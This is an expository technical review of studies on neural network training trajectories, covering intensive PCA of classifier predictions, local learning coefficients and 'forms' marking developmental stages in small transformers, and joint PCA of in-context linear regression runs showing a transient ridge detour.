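### Predictions as probability distributions

Jialin Mao and colleagues compared a much wider range of networks in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, a 2023 preprint that *PNAS* published in 2024. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations. These covered six architectures, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a vision transformer, with 0.3 to 43.9 million weights, and varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, weight decay, data augmentation and random starting weights. Each run contributed about 70 checkpoints, for a total of 151,407. A smaller experiment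 on ImageNet added 792.

For each image, a classifier gives a probability to each of ten labels. Mao and colleagues treat all these probabilities together as one distribution over the possible labellings of the whole dataset. The ten probabilities for an image must add up to 1, so only nine can vary independently, and the distributions for 50,000 training images lie in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Two points serve as landmarks in this space: "ignorance", which gives every label a probability of one tenth on every image, and "truth", which gives the correct label a probability of 1.

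Trajectory PCA on these probabilities would measure distance by subtracting them. Mao and colleagues use the Bhattacharyya distance instead. For checkpoints with probabilities p and q on N images, it is

d(p, q) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √( pₙ(c) qₙ(c) ),

where n runs over the images and c over the labels. The inner sum measures overlap. It equals 1 if the two checkpoints agree completely about an image and is smaller otherwise.

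This distance gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. With two labels, raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.011 produces about fifty times the distance of raising it from 0.50 to 0.51. Averaging the logarithms also keeps the distance useful on large datasets. If two networks have an overlap of 0.99 on each of 50,000 images, the product of the overlaps is about 10⁻²¹⁸, and a distance based directly on that product would be near its maximum for almost any two networks.

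The distance from a checkpoint to truth is exactly half its cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. A loss curve therefore shows only how far a network is from truth. Two networks with the same loss can still be far from each other, so the other distances are worth mapping too.

### Intensive PCA and negative eigenvalues

The squared distances between checkpoints determine the inner products, which determine ordinary PCA scores. Intensive PCA (InPCA) follows the same steps with a different kind of distance.

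1. Put the Bhattacharyya distance between every pair of checkpoints into a square matrix D.
2. Centre D by subtracting the mean of each row and each column and adding back the overall mean, then multiply by −½. Call the result W.
3. Find the eigenvectors of W and order them by the size of their eigenvalues, ignoring the sign.
4. Multiply each eigenvector by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue to get the coordinates.

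W can have negative eigenvalues when D holds Bhattacharyya distances. If D held squared Euclidean distances, W would be the matrix XXᵀ of inner products, which has no negative eigenvalues, and the coordinates would be the ordinary PCA scores.

Three checkpoints and one image are enough to show this. Suppose checkpoint A gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "dog" 0.01, B gives each 0.5, and C gives "cat" 0.01 and "dog" 0.99. The distance from B to either of the others is 0.256, and the distance from A to C is 1.614. If these distances were squared lengths, the three checkpoints would form a triangle with sides of 0.506, 0.506 and 1.271. No such triangle exists, because the two short sides add up to less than the long one.

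InPCA places A and C 1.271 apart on its first axis, with B halfway between them. The squared distance from B to A along this axis is 0.404, which is larger than the required 0.256. The second axis has a negative eigenvalue, so squared differences along it are subtracted. Subtracting 0.148 gives 0.256.

Unlike t-SNE, InPCA reproduces every distance exactly when all its axes are used, but a plot of only the first few axes can distort them. For CIFAR-10, the second axis has a negative eigenvalue, so well-trained networks appear more than 4 units from truth on the plot when their actual distance is below 0.2.

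### How much of the structure a few dimensions keep

The first three dimensions kept 76% of the distance structure on the training images and 63% on the test images. The first 50 kept 98% and 95%, respectively. Mao and colleagues call this measure explained stress. To compute it, they divide the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the discarded dimensions by the sum for all dimensions, take the square root, and subtract the result from one. Explained stress differs from explained variance because squaring gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues.

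The significant result is that so many different networks share the same few dimensions. For one run, 76% would be unremarkable, because three dimensions would capture about 92% of a single long random walk, whose eigenvalues fall as 1/k². But three dimensions would capture less than 1% of the combined structure of 2,296 independent random walks in a high-dimensional space, because each would move in its own directions.

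Training runs do not share a few common directions in weight space. Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same configuration from different starting weights and found that the variance explained by the first few principal components fell in proportion to the number of runs, as one would expect if each run moved in its own directions.

They also tried ordinary PCA on the probabilities. Three components explained 91% of the variance on the training images and 86% on the test images, so the low dimensionality does not depend on InPCA. But the architectures appeared further apart, and a group of stray checkpoints that InPCA had separated from the main path was no longer visible.

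### Progress from ignorance to truth

Networks learn at different speeds, so comparing two runs at the same training step can make identical paths look different. Mao and colleagues therefore index each checkpoint by how far its predictions have progressed from ignorance, where every class is equally likely, to truth, where the correct class has probability one.

They first construct the shortest path between the two landmarks, ignorance and truth. For each image, the square roots of the ten probabilities form a vector of length one, because the probabilities add up to 1. This vector is a point on a sphere, so the shortest path is an arc of a great circle. A number α marks the position along the arc, from 0 at ignorance to 1 at truth. At α = 0.5, the correct label for every image has a probability of about 66%.

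A checkpoint's progress is the α of the closest point on this path, with closeness measured by the average angle over all images. To compare two runs, Mao and colleagues interpolate between checkpoints and average the Bhattacharyya distance between the runs at equal progress.

Real networks do not follow the shortest path, probably because they learn easy images before difficult ones. A network on that path would improve its predictions for every image at the same rate, and it would make no errors after the start because the correct label would always be the most probable.

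Progress differs from accuracy, because a network that is completely certain about every image but wrong about half of them would have a progress of 1. But in the runs themselves, progress accounted for 95% of the variation in training error and 88% of the variation in test error. Mao and colleagues say that training error would have worked about as well for lining up the runs.

Progress measures development independently of PCA, so a turn in a component cannot influence it. But it requires known correct answers, and it measures only how far a network has come towards them. It also hides pauses, which a researcher looking for stages would want to see. If a network stops improving for 10,000 steps and then resumes, all those steps have almost the same progress value.

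### A shared path for different networks

At equal progress, architecture made the largest difference between runs and optimiser made the second largest. Learning rate, batch size and weight decay mattered little. Fully connected networks and image transformers followed somewhat different paths from convolutional networks. The paths of all the convolutional architectures stayed within about 0.1 of each other on average, compared with a distance of 1.15 from ignorance to truth. Runs that differed only in their starting weights were closer still. A large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one but moved along it faster.

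The similarity was weaker on test images, where fully connected networks and image transformers split into separate branches depending on data augmentation. Even on the training images, about 1,500 checkpoints from 370 runs were far from the main path while still at chance accuracy, although more than half of those networks eventually classified every training image correctly. The analysis excludes configurations that failed to train, so it describes the paths of networks that mostly succeeded.

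Mao and colleagues tested how strongly training draws networks to the usual path by training some convolutional networks on random labels and then switching to the correct ones. Most came close to the path within about three epochs. On the way, they passed much nearer to ignorance than they would have on the shortest route from their new starting point.

### Why the path has few dimensions

Mao and colleagues suggest that the main dimensions reflect a common start, a common end, and a common order of learning. They tested this by building new axes from four distributions: ignorance, truth, and two averages of checkpoints, one from early and one from late in training. These axes preserved the distances between checkpoints about as well as the original ones. A shared order of learning, from easy images to difficult ones, could therefore account for much of the pattern.

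That finding is about how networks develop, but it doesn't imply separate stages. Difficulty could vary continuously, with no point at which a network finishes learning one kind of image and begins another. The smooth curves on the published plots aren't evidence either way, because Mao and colleagues drew them by hand to guide the reader.

Training paths also had few dimensions when there was little to learn from the data, as with networks trained on random labels or on artificial data with no dominant directions. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* finds a similarly rapid fall in the PCA eigenvalues for linear regression, which is simple enough to analyse mathematically. A few components can therefore summarise training well even when the network never acquires anything comparable to an induction head.

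## Essential dynamics and the search for developmental stages, 2024

Biologists divide an embryo's growth into stages, each ending in a milestone that all embryos of the species reach. In February 2024, Hoogland and colleagues asked whether transformers also develop in stages. They used the local learning coefficient (LLC), which estimates a model's complexity from how the loss behaves near its current weights. They also used trajectory PCA, which follows the model's outputs, and called it essential dynamics after the protein method. They located the boundaries between stages with the LLC and treated turns in the PCA curves as supporting evidence.

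### Two small transformers

The first model was a language model with two layers of attention heads, the fewest in which Olsson and colleagues had found induction heads. It had 3.36 million weights and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps but mostly used those from every hundredth step. For the function vectors, they recorded logits at 10,000 randomly chosen positions, each in a different passage.

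The second model had 51,717 weights and learned in-context linear regression. Each sequence had four coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution and eight inputs x, each a list of four standard normal numbers. Each y was the sum of the four numbers in x, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus random noise with a variance of 0.125. The loss was the squared error of the model's predictions.

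The best prediction for the first y in a sequence is zero, because each coefficient is as likely to be positive as negative. The expected squared error is then 4.125 (1 for each of the four unknown coefficients, plus the noise). Four pairs would be enough to work out the coefficients exactly if there were no noise. With noise, a good predictor improves quickly over the first four pairs and then more slowly, as further pairs average out the noise. Each of the 500,000 training steps used new sequences, so the model could not succeed by memorising them.

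Hoogland and colleagues built the regression model's function vectors from its outputs on 1,024 fixed sequences. The network returns five numbers at each of 16 positions in a sequence, and they recorded all 80. Only eight of these are predictions that count towards the loss. PCA treats all 80 alike, so the other nine tenths can influence the components even though they have no meaning for the task. The 5,000 checkpoints were spaced 100 steps apart, so only about ten cover the first 1,000 steps.

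### The local learning coefficient

A network usually has many ways to change its weights without changing its loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much of this freedom there is near a given setting of the weights. A lower LLC means more freedom, and so a simpler model. The measure comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different weights can give the same function.

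Within a small region around the weights w*, V(ε) is the volume of the weights whose loss is at most ε above the loss at w*. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. The LLC is defined as the exponent λ.

With a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has volume 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the volume is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. In simple sums like these the contributions add, so a loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1. The LLC does not measure steepness, since multiplying w² by 100 makes the valley much narrower but leaves the exponent at 1/2.

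No one can calculate this exponent exactly for a real transformer. Hoogland and colleagues estimated it by starting at a checkpoint and taking many small random steps that favour low loss, with a pull back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is the average rise in loss over these steps, multiplied by a constant. When moving in many directions barely raises the loss, the steps often land where loss is low, so the estimate is small.

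The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is generally not at one. The researchers acknowledge that their use of the LLC goes beyond what the theory justifies. They defend it by arguing that the resulting stages match independent measurements of what the models learned.

### Stages from plateaus

The idea that a plateau in the LLC marks a boundary comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner with n data points prefers the solution with the lowest value of nL + λ log n, where L is the solution's loss and λ its LLC. When data are scarce, it can prefer a simple solution (L₁, λ₁) to a more complex one with a lower loss (L₂, λ₂). It keeps the simple solution until n(L₁ − L₂) exceeds (λ₂ − λ₁) log n, then switches to the complex one. Hoogland and colleagues note that it is unclear whether gradient descent behaves the same way.

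To find the plateaus, they smoothed the LLC curve and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. A boundary is a point where the slope is zero, or where it reaches a minimum below a chosen tolerance. The procedure gave five stages for each model.

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | predicts from the current token alone |
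| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | heads that attend to the previous token begin to form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | induction heads and in-context learning |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | none found |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | predicts zero for every input |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | in-context learning |
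| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | many scaling weights near the output shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | the shrinkage spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | none found |

Evidence independent of the LLC supports several of these boundaries. At the end of LM1, the language model's predictions were closest to the frequencies with which one token follows another in the training text. Deleting the model's information about token positions had no effect on the loss before that point but raised it afterward. In the regression model, the average squared prediction reached its minimum of about 0.1 shortly after the end of LR1, as expected from a model that has learned to predict zero.

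LR3 and LR4 are the most interesting stages for anyone who relies on the loss curve, because the loss fell by only 0.12 over 280,000 steps while the LLC fell by 56. The model became simpler during these stages, but also worse at predicting from unusually large inputs.

The number of stages is less certain than it appears in the table, because it depends on the tolerance. A looser tolerance adds four possible boundaries to the regression model's training run, at 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000 steps.

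### Circles, vertices and forms

For the second method, Hoogland and colleagues kept the first three components, smoothed each score over time, and plotted the scores in pairs. They studied how the resulting curves bend.

The osculating circle at a point of a curve is the circle that best fits the curve there. It is small where the curve bends sharply and large where the curve is nearly straight. At a vertex, the curve follows this circle for longer than it does at most points, as if briefly orbiting the circle's centre.

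Their example is the parabola (t, 1 − t²), which has its top at (0, 1). The osculating circle there has radius ½ and centre (0, ½). The squared distance from the centre to a point on the parabola is

t² + (½ − t²)² = ¼ + t⁴.

The t² terms cancel, and there are no t or t³ terms. By t = 0.2, the curve has moved about 0.2 sideways, but its distance from the centre has changed by only 0.3%. A vertex is a point where the first three derivatives of the squared distance are zero. At every other point of the parabola, the third derivative is not zero and the curve crosses its circle.

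Plotting the centres of the circles makes vertices easier to find. For this parabola, the centre for the point at t is (−4t³, ½ − 3t²). As t approaches zero, the centre slows down, stops at (0, ½), and then turns back, forming a sharp point. Hoogland and colleagues looked for these sharp points and for places where many circles bunch together.

A cusp is a sharp point in the trajectory itself. Formally, they required both the velocity and acceleration of the curve to be zero there, but in practice they looked for abrupt changes in direction. They treated a cusp as the limiting case of a vertex, where the osculating circle has radius zero.

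A single vertex is weak evidence, since a random walk also produces one when its second score is plotted against its first, giving a parabola. They therefore interpreted only what they called forms. A form is a training step together with a point in function space. In each of the three plots, the point must be either the centre of the circle at a vertex or the location of a cusp, with every vertex or cusp occurring at that step. At about 34,500 steps, for example, the regression model had a cusp in the plot of the first two components and vertices in the other two plots.

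The form is a function, because every point in the space of components corresponds to a list of outputs. The network usually doesn't compute this function at any checkpoint, because its trajectory passes around the form without reaching it.

### A heuristic learned first

Hoogland and colleagues offer a toy model of why a network would circle a function that it never computes. In the model, this function is a heuristic, a rough rule that is easier to learn than the correct answers.

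Suppose the heuristic h applies to some of the inputs, which we can call J. Let f be the network's current function and f* the correct one. With squared error as the loss, the gradient on J depends on the difference f − f*, which splits into two parts:

f − f* = (f − h) + (h − f*).

The first part pulls the network towards the heuristic h, and the second corrects the heuristic's mistakes. If small weight changes can easily move the network towards h but can hardly correct those mistakes, the second part has little effect for now. The network then trains as if h were correct on J, while still learning the correct answers elsewhere.

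The distance to h falls quickly until the network has gained what it can from the heuristic. The total loss keeps falling throughout because performance on the other inputs is still improving. One part of the learning would therefore end without the loss reaching a plateau or the weights ceasing to change. This matters for the language model because its loss has no clear plateaus.

The toy model makes forms plausible, but it doesn't predict them. The minimum of a distance is normally rounded, but a form requires a minimum where the first three derivatives are zero, as in the parabola example. Hoogland and colleagues add this as an assumption.

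### How closely the forms match the stage ends

They found two forms for the language model and four for the regression model. The table pairs each form with the stage end they listed for it.

| Model | Form | Stage end | Form relative to stage end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 7,000 | 6,500 | 8% later |
| Language | 17,700 | 17,000 | 4% later |
| Regression | 2,500 | 1,000 | 2.5 times as late |
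| Regression | 34,500 | 40,000 | 14% earlier |
| Regression | 106,100 | 126,000 | 16% earlier |
| Regression | 168,900 | 320,000 | 47% earlier |

The two language forms are each close to a stage boundary, although the boundaries at 900 and 8,500 steps have no form. By a crude calculation, two randomly placed forms would both fall within 700 steps of one of the four boundaries about 1% of the time, since those steps make up 11% of the run. But Hoogland and colleagues did not analyse forms in the last stage, which takes up two thirds of training. If only the first 17,700 steps are counted, the share rises to 32% and the chance that both forms fall near a boundary rises to about 10%.

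Two of the regression model's four forms match the stage boundaries poorly. The first comes well after the end of LR1, and the paper gives no coordinates for it, so we know when it occurs but not which function it corresponds to. The last falls in the middle of LR4. The paper interprets it as a sign of another boundary within that stage, where the looser tolerance gives one at 220,000 steps. This is a reasonable suggestion, but it means the form no longer confirms a boundary that the LLC had already found.

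They also estimated when the trajectory orbited each form. In the regression model, it orbited the middle two forms from 30,000 to 40,000 steps and from 90,000 to 125,000 steps, so the orbits ended almost exactly when the stages did. In the language model, the orbits lasted from 6,500 to 10,000 steps and from 17,500 to 25,000 steps, so they began when the stages ended. If a form marks the completion of what a network learns in a stage, it is hard to see why this timing should differ between the two models.

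The first form in the language model is related to the pivot that Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022. Hoogland and colleagues used far more checkpoints and found a smooth bend instead of the sharp corner, with a vertex in the plot of the first two components. The bend came at about 0.7 billion tokens, before induction heads began to form at around 0.9 billion. It therefore marks where the model's improvement started to change direction, and most of the gain in in-context learning came later.

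Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model, the control that Olsson and colleagues had used, but reported only its LLC and behaviour. It would have been useful to know whether the one-layer model had a form at 7,000 steps.

### What the two language forms seemed to encode

To interpret a form, Hoogland and colleagues looked for positions in the text where its logits were unusually high or low.

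In the first form, at 7,000 steps, many of the high logits were at positions where the next token begins with a space. A leading space usually marks the start of a new word, as when " the" follows "of". The low logits tended to be in the middle of a word. The researchers summarise the form as a heuristic for keeping words short. This rule would make sense for a model that has learned little beyond short sequences of tokens.

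The form's coordinates, 99, −5 and 14, complicate this reading. About 98% of the form's squared length lies along the first component, so the form is nearly a copy of that component. The first component also showed the same preference for new words when they tested it separately. One could have learned much the same thing from the first component's loadings, without using circles or vertices.

The second form, at 17,700 steps, had coordinates of −21, 33 and 30, so it mixed all three components. Its extreme logits often belonged to repeated sequences. In one passage, the name "Europa" appeared as the tokens " Euro", "p" and "a". When " Euro" and "p" appeared again 56 tokens later, the form had a high logit for the next position. Induction heads complete this kind of pattern, and they had formed during the previous stage.

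The evidence for the second form is better. Repeated sequences were more common among its extreme logits than in the text as a whole, and the test distinguished it from the second component. But the comparison did not include the third component or other mixtures of the three, so we can't tell whether the content is specific to this point or is shared by a wide region around it.

The regression forms have no comparable interpretation.

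### Comparison with a random walk

The table compares the two models' explained variances with those of a high-dimensional random walk.

| | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 61% | 15% | 7% |
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% |
| Regression model | 65% | 8% | 5% |

The principal components of the language model's trajectory explain almost the same shares of variance as those of a random walk, where the first component explains about 61%. Hoogland and colleagues used the 61% figure elsewhere in the same paper, when they applied PCA to the vectors that represent token positions in the language model and found Lissajous curves. The first component explained 94.2% of the variance at step 6,400, far above 61%, so they concluded that the vectors lay roughly along a line. They did not make the same comparison for the training trajectory, where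 it would have been much less favourable.

A network that learned many unrelated skills of equal size, one after another, would have the same shares, so the resemblance does not show that the model changed at random.

The regression model's departure from the formula also does not show that its turns are meaningful. Steady movement in one direction raises the first component's share of the variance in a random walk too. The second component's low share means that the remaining variance is spread over more components than in a simple walk, and the 72 untrained outputs per sequence could be one reason.

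The timing of the turns is more informative than the variances. The language model's second score turned near step 7,000, whereas in a random walk of 50,000 equal steps it turns at 25,000. The regression model's first score stopped moving near step 34,500, while a random walk's first score keeps moving in one direction until the end. Neither model therefore followed the simplest kind of random walk, and the close match in the language model's variances is partly a coincidence.

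In an appendix, Hoogland and colleagues accept that Lissajous curves should be the null hypothesis, and that a turning point alone is not evidence of an important event. But they point out that their models' scores look like cosines for only part of training, while those of a simulated random walk of 5,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions were cosines throughout.

This reply works against a random walk with equal steps, but not against one whose steps shrink over time, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein had found to fit whole training runs best. In such a walk, the scores oscillate early on, then all level off once the steps become very small, because the inner products between checkpoints hardly change. A fair test would compare the two trajectories with a random walk whose steps shrink at the same rate as the network's.

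The learning rate, at least, can't explain the turns. It was constant for the language model, and for the regression model it rose steadily for the first 250,000 steps, a period that includes all four forms.

### The demand for agreement across all projections

They also reply that a form must appear in all three plots at once, which a chance turn is unlikely to do. This requirement does rule out a form at the most conspicuous turn of an ideal random walk, its halfway point. The plots of the second score against the first and the third against the second each have a vertex there. But the plot of the third score against the first is an S-shaped cubic that is straight at its midpoint, so it has no circle to orbit there.

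The restriction is too strong for any trajectory that keeps moving. A circle in space can't look like a circle from three perpendicular directions. This can be shown algebraically in three steps.

1. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the squared differences between the three scores and the form's three coordinates. The squared distance to the form is d₁ + d₂ in one plot, d₁ + d₃ in another, and d₂ + d₃ in the last. At a form, the first three derivatives of each sum are zero.
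2. Adding the first two sums, subtracting the last and halving the result gives d₁. The first three derivatives of d₁ are therefore zero as well, and the same goes for d₂ and d₃.
3. The first derivative of d₁ is twice the difference between score and coordinate, multiplied by the score's slope. It is zero if the slope is zero or if the score equals the coordinate. But if the score equals the coordinate, the second derivative is twice the square of the slope, so the slope must be zero anyway.

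The forms that Hoogland and colleagues found would be exact only if all three scores stopped changing at the same instant. They report seeing stops in some of the two-dimensional plots but none in the trajectory as a whole, so the forms must be approximate. They don't say how close an approximation has to be.

They derived similar equations and checked the first of them, which says that each score must either have a slope of zero or equal the form's coordinate. For the scores that were not near a turning point, the agreement looks good:

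| Model | Step | Component | Score | Form's coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 7,000 | 1 | 109 | 99 |
| Language | 17,700 | 1 | −31 | −21 |
| Language | 17,700 | 2 | 33 | 33 |
| Regression | 34,500 | 3 | 45 | 45 |
| Regression | 106,100 | 1 | 64 | 61 |
| Regression | 168,900 | 2 | 68 | 63 |

But much of this agreement is automatic. When a curve reaches its highest point, the centre of its osculating circle is directly below it, as in the parabola example, where both have a horizontal coordinate of zero. So if one score in a plot is at a turning point, the other score will match the centre's coordinate whether or not there is a form. The six scores in the table also do not satisfy the next equation, which requires their slopes to be zero.

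An appendix gives a looser definition, in which a form is the centre of a sphere that the trajectory follows in three-dimensional space. This version has the opposite weakness. The centre has three coordinates, and the three derivatives impose three conditions, so almost every point on almost any space curve has a suitable sphere. A random walk has one at its halfway point. Its scores are proportional to cos θ, ½cos 2θ and ⅓cos 3θ, with θ running from 0 to π. If s is the angle past the halfway point, the squared distance from the point (0, ½, 0) is

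sin² s + cos⁴ s + (sin² 3s)/9.

The s² terms have coefficients 1, −2 and 1, so they cancel. The first term in the distance that varies with s is the s⁴ term, as a form requires.

Hoogland and colleagues also used a check that involves no smoothing. They plotted the squared distance from each checkpoint to each form whose coordinates they had, this time in function space, and found curves with flat bottoms at the expected times. In the language model, the test loss kept falling smoothly through both periods. This check is their best evidence because it includes movement outside the three components, which the sphere does not capture. However, readers must still judge by eye whether the curves are flat enough. The researchers do not report running the search for forms or this check on simulated random walks, so it is unknown how often either would succeed by chance.

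### The retitled versions

Later versions of the paper omit the analysis of forms. A short workshop version, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers* (Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues), attributes the language model's stages to changes in the LLC. The full revision that followed, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), keeps the LLC, the ten stages and the measurements of what the models learned in each, but leaves out essential dynamics and forms without giving a reason. It does cite Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, as a warning about studying loss landscapes with dimensionality reduction.

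Hoogland et al. (2025) gave the journal version a more cautious title, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, replacing "drives" with "and". They describe the link between the LLC and development as suggestive.

Removing the analysis doesn't refute it, and may simply have been meant to make the paper more focused. But the revision strengthened the LLC results by reporting five training runs of each model, with different starting weights and data order. The first four language stages appeared in all five runs, and three of the runs split the last stage further. All five regression stages appeared in every run. The coordinates and timings of the forms come from only one run of each model.

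## Joint PCA of many training runs, 2025

The forms found in 2024 came from a single run of each model, and the researchers had no list of functions to compare them with. In January 2025, Carroll and colleagues, including Hoogland, trained 24 transformers on in-context linear regression. They plotted all the runs on the same axes, along with the functions that such a network might learn according to theory.

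### Task diversity and the two ideal predictors

Raventós and colleagues introduced this version of the problem in 2023. A task is a list t of eight coefficients, twice as many as in 2024, and each sequence has 16 pairs. As before, y is the inner product t·x plus noise of variance σ² = 0.125. Hoogland and colleagues had drawn new coefficients for every sequence, whereas Carroll and colleagues drew a pool of M tasks before training and took each training sequence's task from that pool. M, the task diversity, ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one further run, written M = ∞, drew a new task for every sequence.

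A model can predict the next y in two sensible ways. The first is ridge regression, which ignores the pool and treats the coefficients as eight unknown numbers. If X is the table of the x's seen so far, one per row, and y the list of their answers, ridge estimates

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

and predicts t̂·x for the next x. The term σ²I pulls the estimate towards zero. Ridge is the best possible predictor when every task is new, so it generalises to tasks that the model has never met.

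The second way is dMMSE, short for discrete minimum mean squared error. It knows the M tasks in the pool and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs seen so far:

t̂ = Σₘ wₘtₘ / Σₘ wₘ, where wₘ = exp( −Σᵢ (yᵢ − tₘ·xᵢ)² / 2σ² ).

This is the best possible predictor for the training sequences, but it can fail badly on a task outside the pool.

Suppose each task is a single coefficient, the pool contains only the tasks 1 and −1, and the first pair is x = 1, y = 0.5. Ridge estimates 0.5/1.125, or about 0.44. For dMMSE, the squared errors of the two tasks are 0.25 and 2.25, so their weights are e⁻¹ and e⁻⁹ and the estimate is 0.9993. If the true coefficient is 1 and noise lowered y, dMMSE is almost exactly right. If the true coefficient is 0.5, more pairs will bring ridge closer to it, while dMMSE stays at 1.

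As M grows, the pool approximates the normal distribution more closely and dMMSE approaches ridge. A network trained on a larger pool would therefore have to memorise more tasks for a smaller improvement over ridge.

### Stacking 24 runs

All 24 networks had the same initial weights and trained on batches of 1,024 new sequences. The learning rate rose steadily for the first 50,000 of the 150,000 steps and then stayed constant.

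All 512 evaluation sequences came from one task. Carroll and colleagues included this task in every pool, which makes the evaluation set in-distribution for every run. They recorded only the 16 predictions per sequence that count towards the loss, which avoided the untrained outputs that had filled most of the regression function vectors in 2024. They then used joint trajectory PCA, as Olsson and colleagues had with loss vectors. Stacking the 24 trajectory matrices gives one table of 52,872 rows. PCA subtracts the mean of all these rows, so differences between runs count as variation along with changes over time, and each run becomes a curve in the same plane. In a new final step, they computed the outputs of ridge and each dMMSE predictor on the same 512 sequences and projected those vectors into the plane as fixed points.

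PCA determined the axes before the ideal predictors were added, so the predictors did not affect the axes. Including them would barely have changed the axes anyway, since they would have been only two dozen rows among 52,872. Joint PCA does not require networks with different training data. Carroll and colleagues suggest using it on runs that differ only in random seed, and *Structural Inference* (2025) applied it to measurements of one language model on several datasets.

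The first two components capture only 27.5% of the variance, so two points that coincide in the plot could be far apart in function space. The researchers therefore also measured distances to the ideal predictors using the full vectors.

### The detour through ridge

| Task diversity M | Path in the plane | Where training ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | directly to dMMSE, or nearly so | dMMSE |
| 16 to 128 | bends towards ridge, then turns to dMMSE | dMMSE |
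| 182 and 256 | towards ridge, then part of the way back | between the two |
| 362 and above | directly to ridge | ridge |

Carroll and colleagues call the detour in the second row transient ridge. Earlier work had found parts of this pattern. Raventós and colleagues had identified the threshold above which transformers end at ridge, and Panwar and colleagues (2024) had seen the loss on new tasks fall and then rise again. Carroll and colleagues reproduced this rise using sequences with tasks newly drawn from the normal distribution. For M from 16 to 128, this out-of-distribution loss fell towards ridge's level and later rose to dMMSE's.

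That curve alone could also come from a network that got steadily better at the tasks in its pool while its behaviour on other tasks drifted as a side effect. Joint trajectory PCA helps test this because its evaluation set contains only a task from the pool, and the paths bend towards ridge there too. The run with M = 64 had its lowest out-of-distribution loss at step 9,200. By then it had seen roughly 147,000 sequences from the evaluation task, but it still handled that task much as it would a new one.

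The lowest out-of-distribution loss came later for larger pools, at step 2,570 for M = 16, 3,180 for M = 32, 9,200 for M = 64, 14,700 for M = 128 and 29,700 for M = 256. The learning rate was still rising at all of these steps. It was almost six times as high at step 14,700 as at step 2,570, so comparing step numbers alone underestimates how much more training the larger pools needed.

The turning points of the second score coincide with these minima, and Carroll and colleagues say this agreement is their only reason for treating the turns as meaningful.

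Three smaller architectures showed the same pattern, with slightly lower thresholds. The exact threshold is less certain because the main results come from one random seed, and the loss of the runs with M = 182 and M = 256 was still falling slowly when training stopped. With more training, those runs might not have ended "between the two".

### Which predictions drive each component

Carroll and colleagues grouped the 8,192 loadings of each component by position in the sequence and averaged the absolute values in each group. The third, fourth and fifth predictions contribute most to the second component, and the first two contribute most to the third component. The later predictions contribute most to the fourth component, whose pattern is almost the reverse of the second's.

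A rough calculation shows why the third to fifth predictions should separate ridge from dMMSE. One pair carries at most about ½log₂(1 + 8/0.125) ≈ 3 bits of information about which task generated it. Picking one task out of 64 takes 6 bits, so dMMSE can often identify the task after two pairs, in time for the third prediction. At that point ridge has two equations for eight unknowns and fails to recover about three quarters of the signal. At the first prediction neither has any pairs to use, so with a large pool both predict something close to zero. Late in the sequence, ridge has enough pairs to estimate the task well, and the two nearly agree again.

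The second component therefore has its largest loadings where the two ideal predictors differ most. This pattern is better evidence of what the component means than the shape of the curve is, because nothing in PCA favours those positions over others. If the function vectors had held only the sixteenth prediction of each sequence, ridge and dMMSE would have been almost the same point, and the effect could easily have been missed.

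The detour is clearest in the plot of the second score against the fourth, where the run with M = 128 turns back sharply. The loadings indicate that this movement combines changes in the early predictions and in the late predictions, where the ideal predictors barely differ. They don't show the direction of these changes because the averaging ignores signs. Two positions can both contribute heavily to a component while their predictions move in opposite directions.

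### What 24 unrelated runs would give

For a single run, 27.5% of the variance in two components would be very low, since a random walk has 76% there, but the comparison is different for 24 runs. If all the runs start from one point, vary equally, and move in their own directions, steps from different runs are almost perpendicular, like the steps of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's random walk. The shares of variance again follow from the inner products.

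1. Measure every checkpoint from the common starting point. Checkpoints from different runs have inner products of zero, so the large table of inner products consists of 24 identical blocks, one per run, with zeros everywhere else.
2. Take an eigenvector u of one block and choose 24 numbers that add up to zero. Multiply u by the first number for the first run, by the second for the second run, and so on. The result is an eigenvector of the whole table, with the same eigenvalue as u. Its entries add up to zero, so subtracting the overall mean doesn't change it.
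3. There are 23 independent ways to choose such numbers, so every eigenvalue of a block occurs 23 times. The one remaining combination, with equal numbers for all runs, has a largest eigenvalue no bigger than theirs.
4. At least 23 components are therefore tied for first place, and none of them can explain more than 1/23 of the variance. Two components explain at most 2/23, or 8.7%, even if every run moves in a perfectly straight line.
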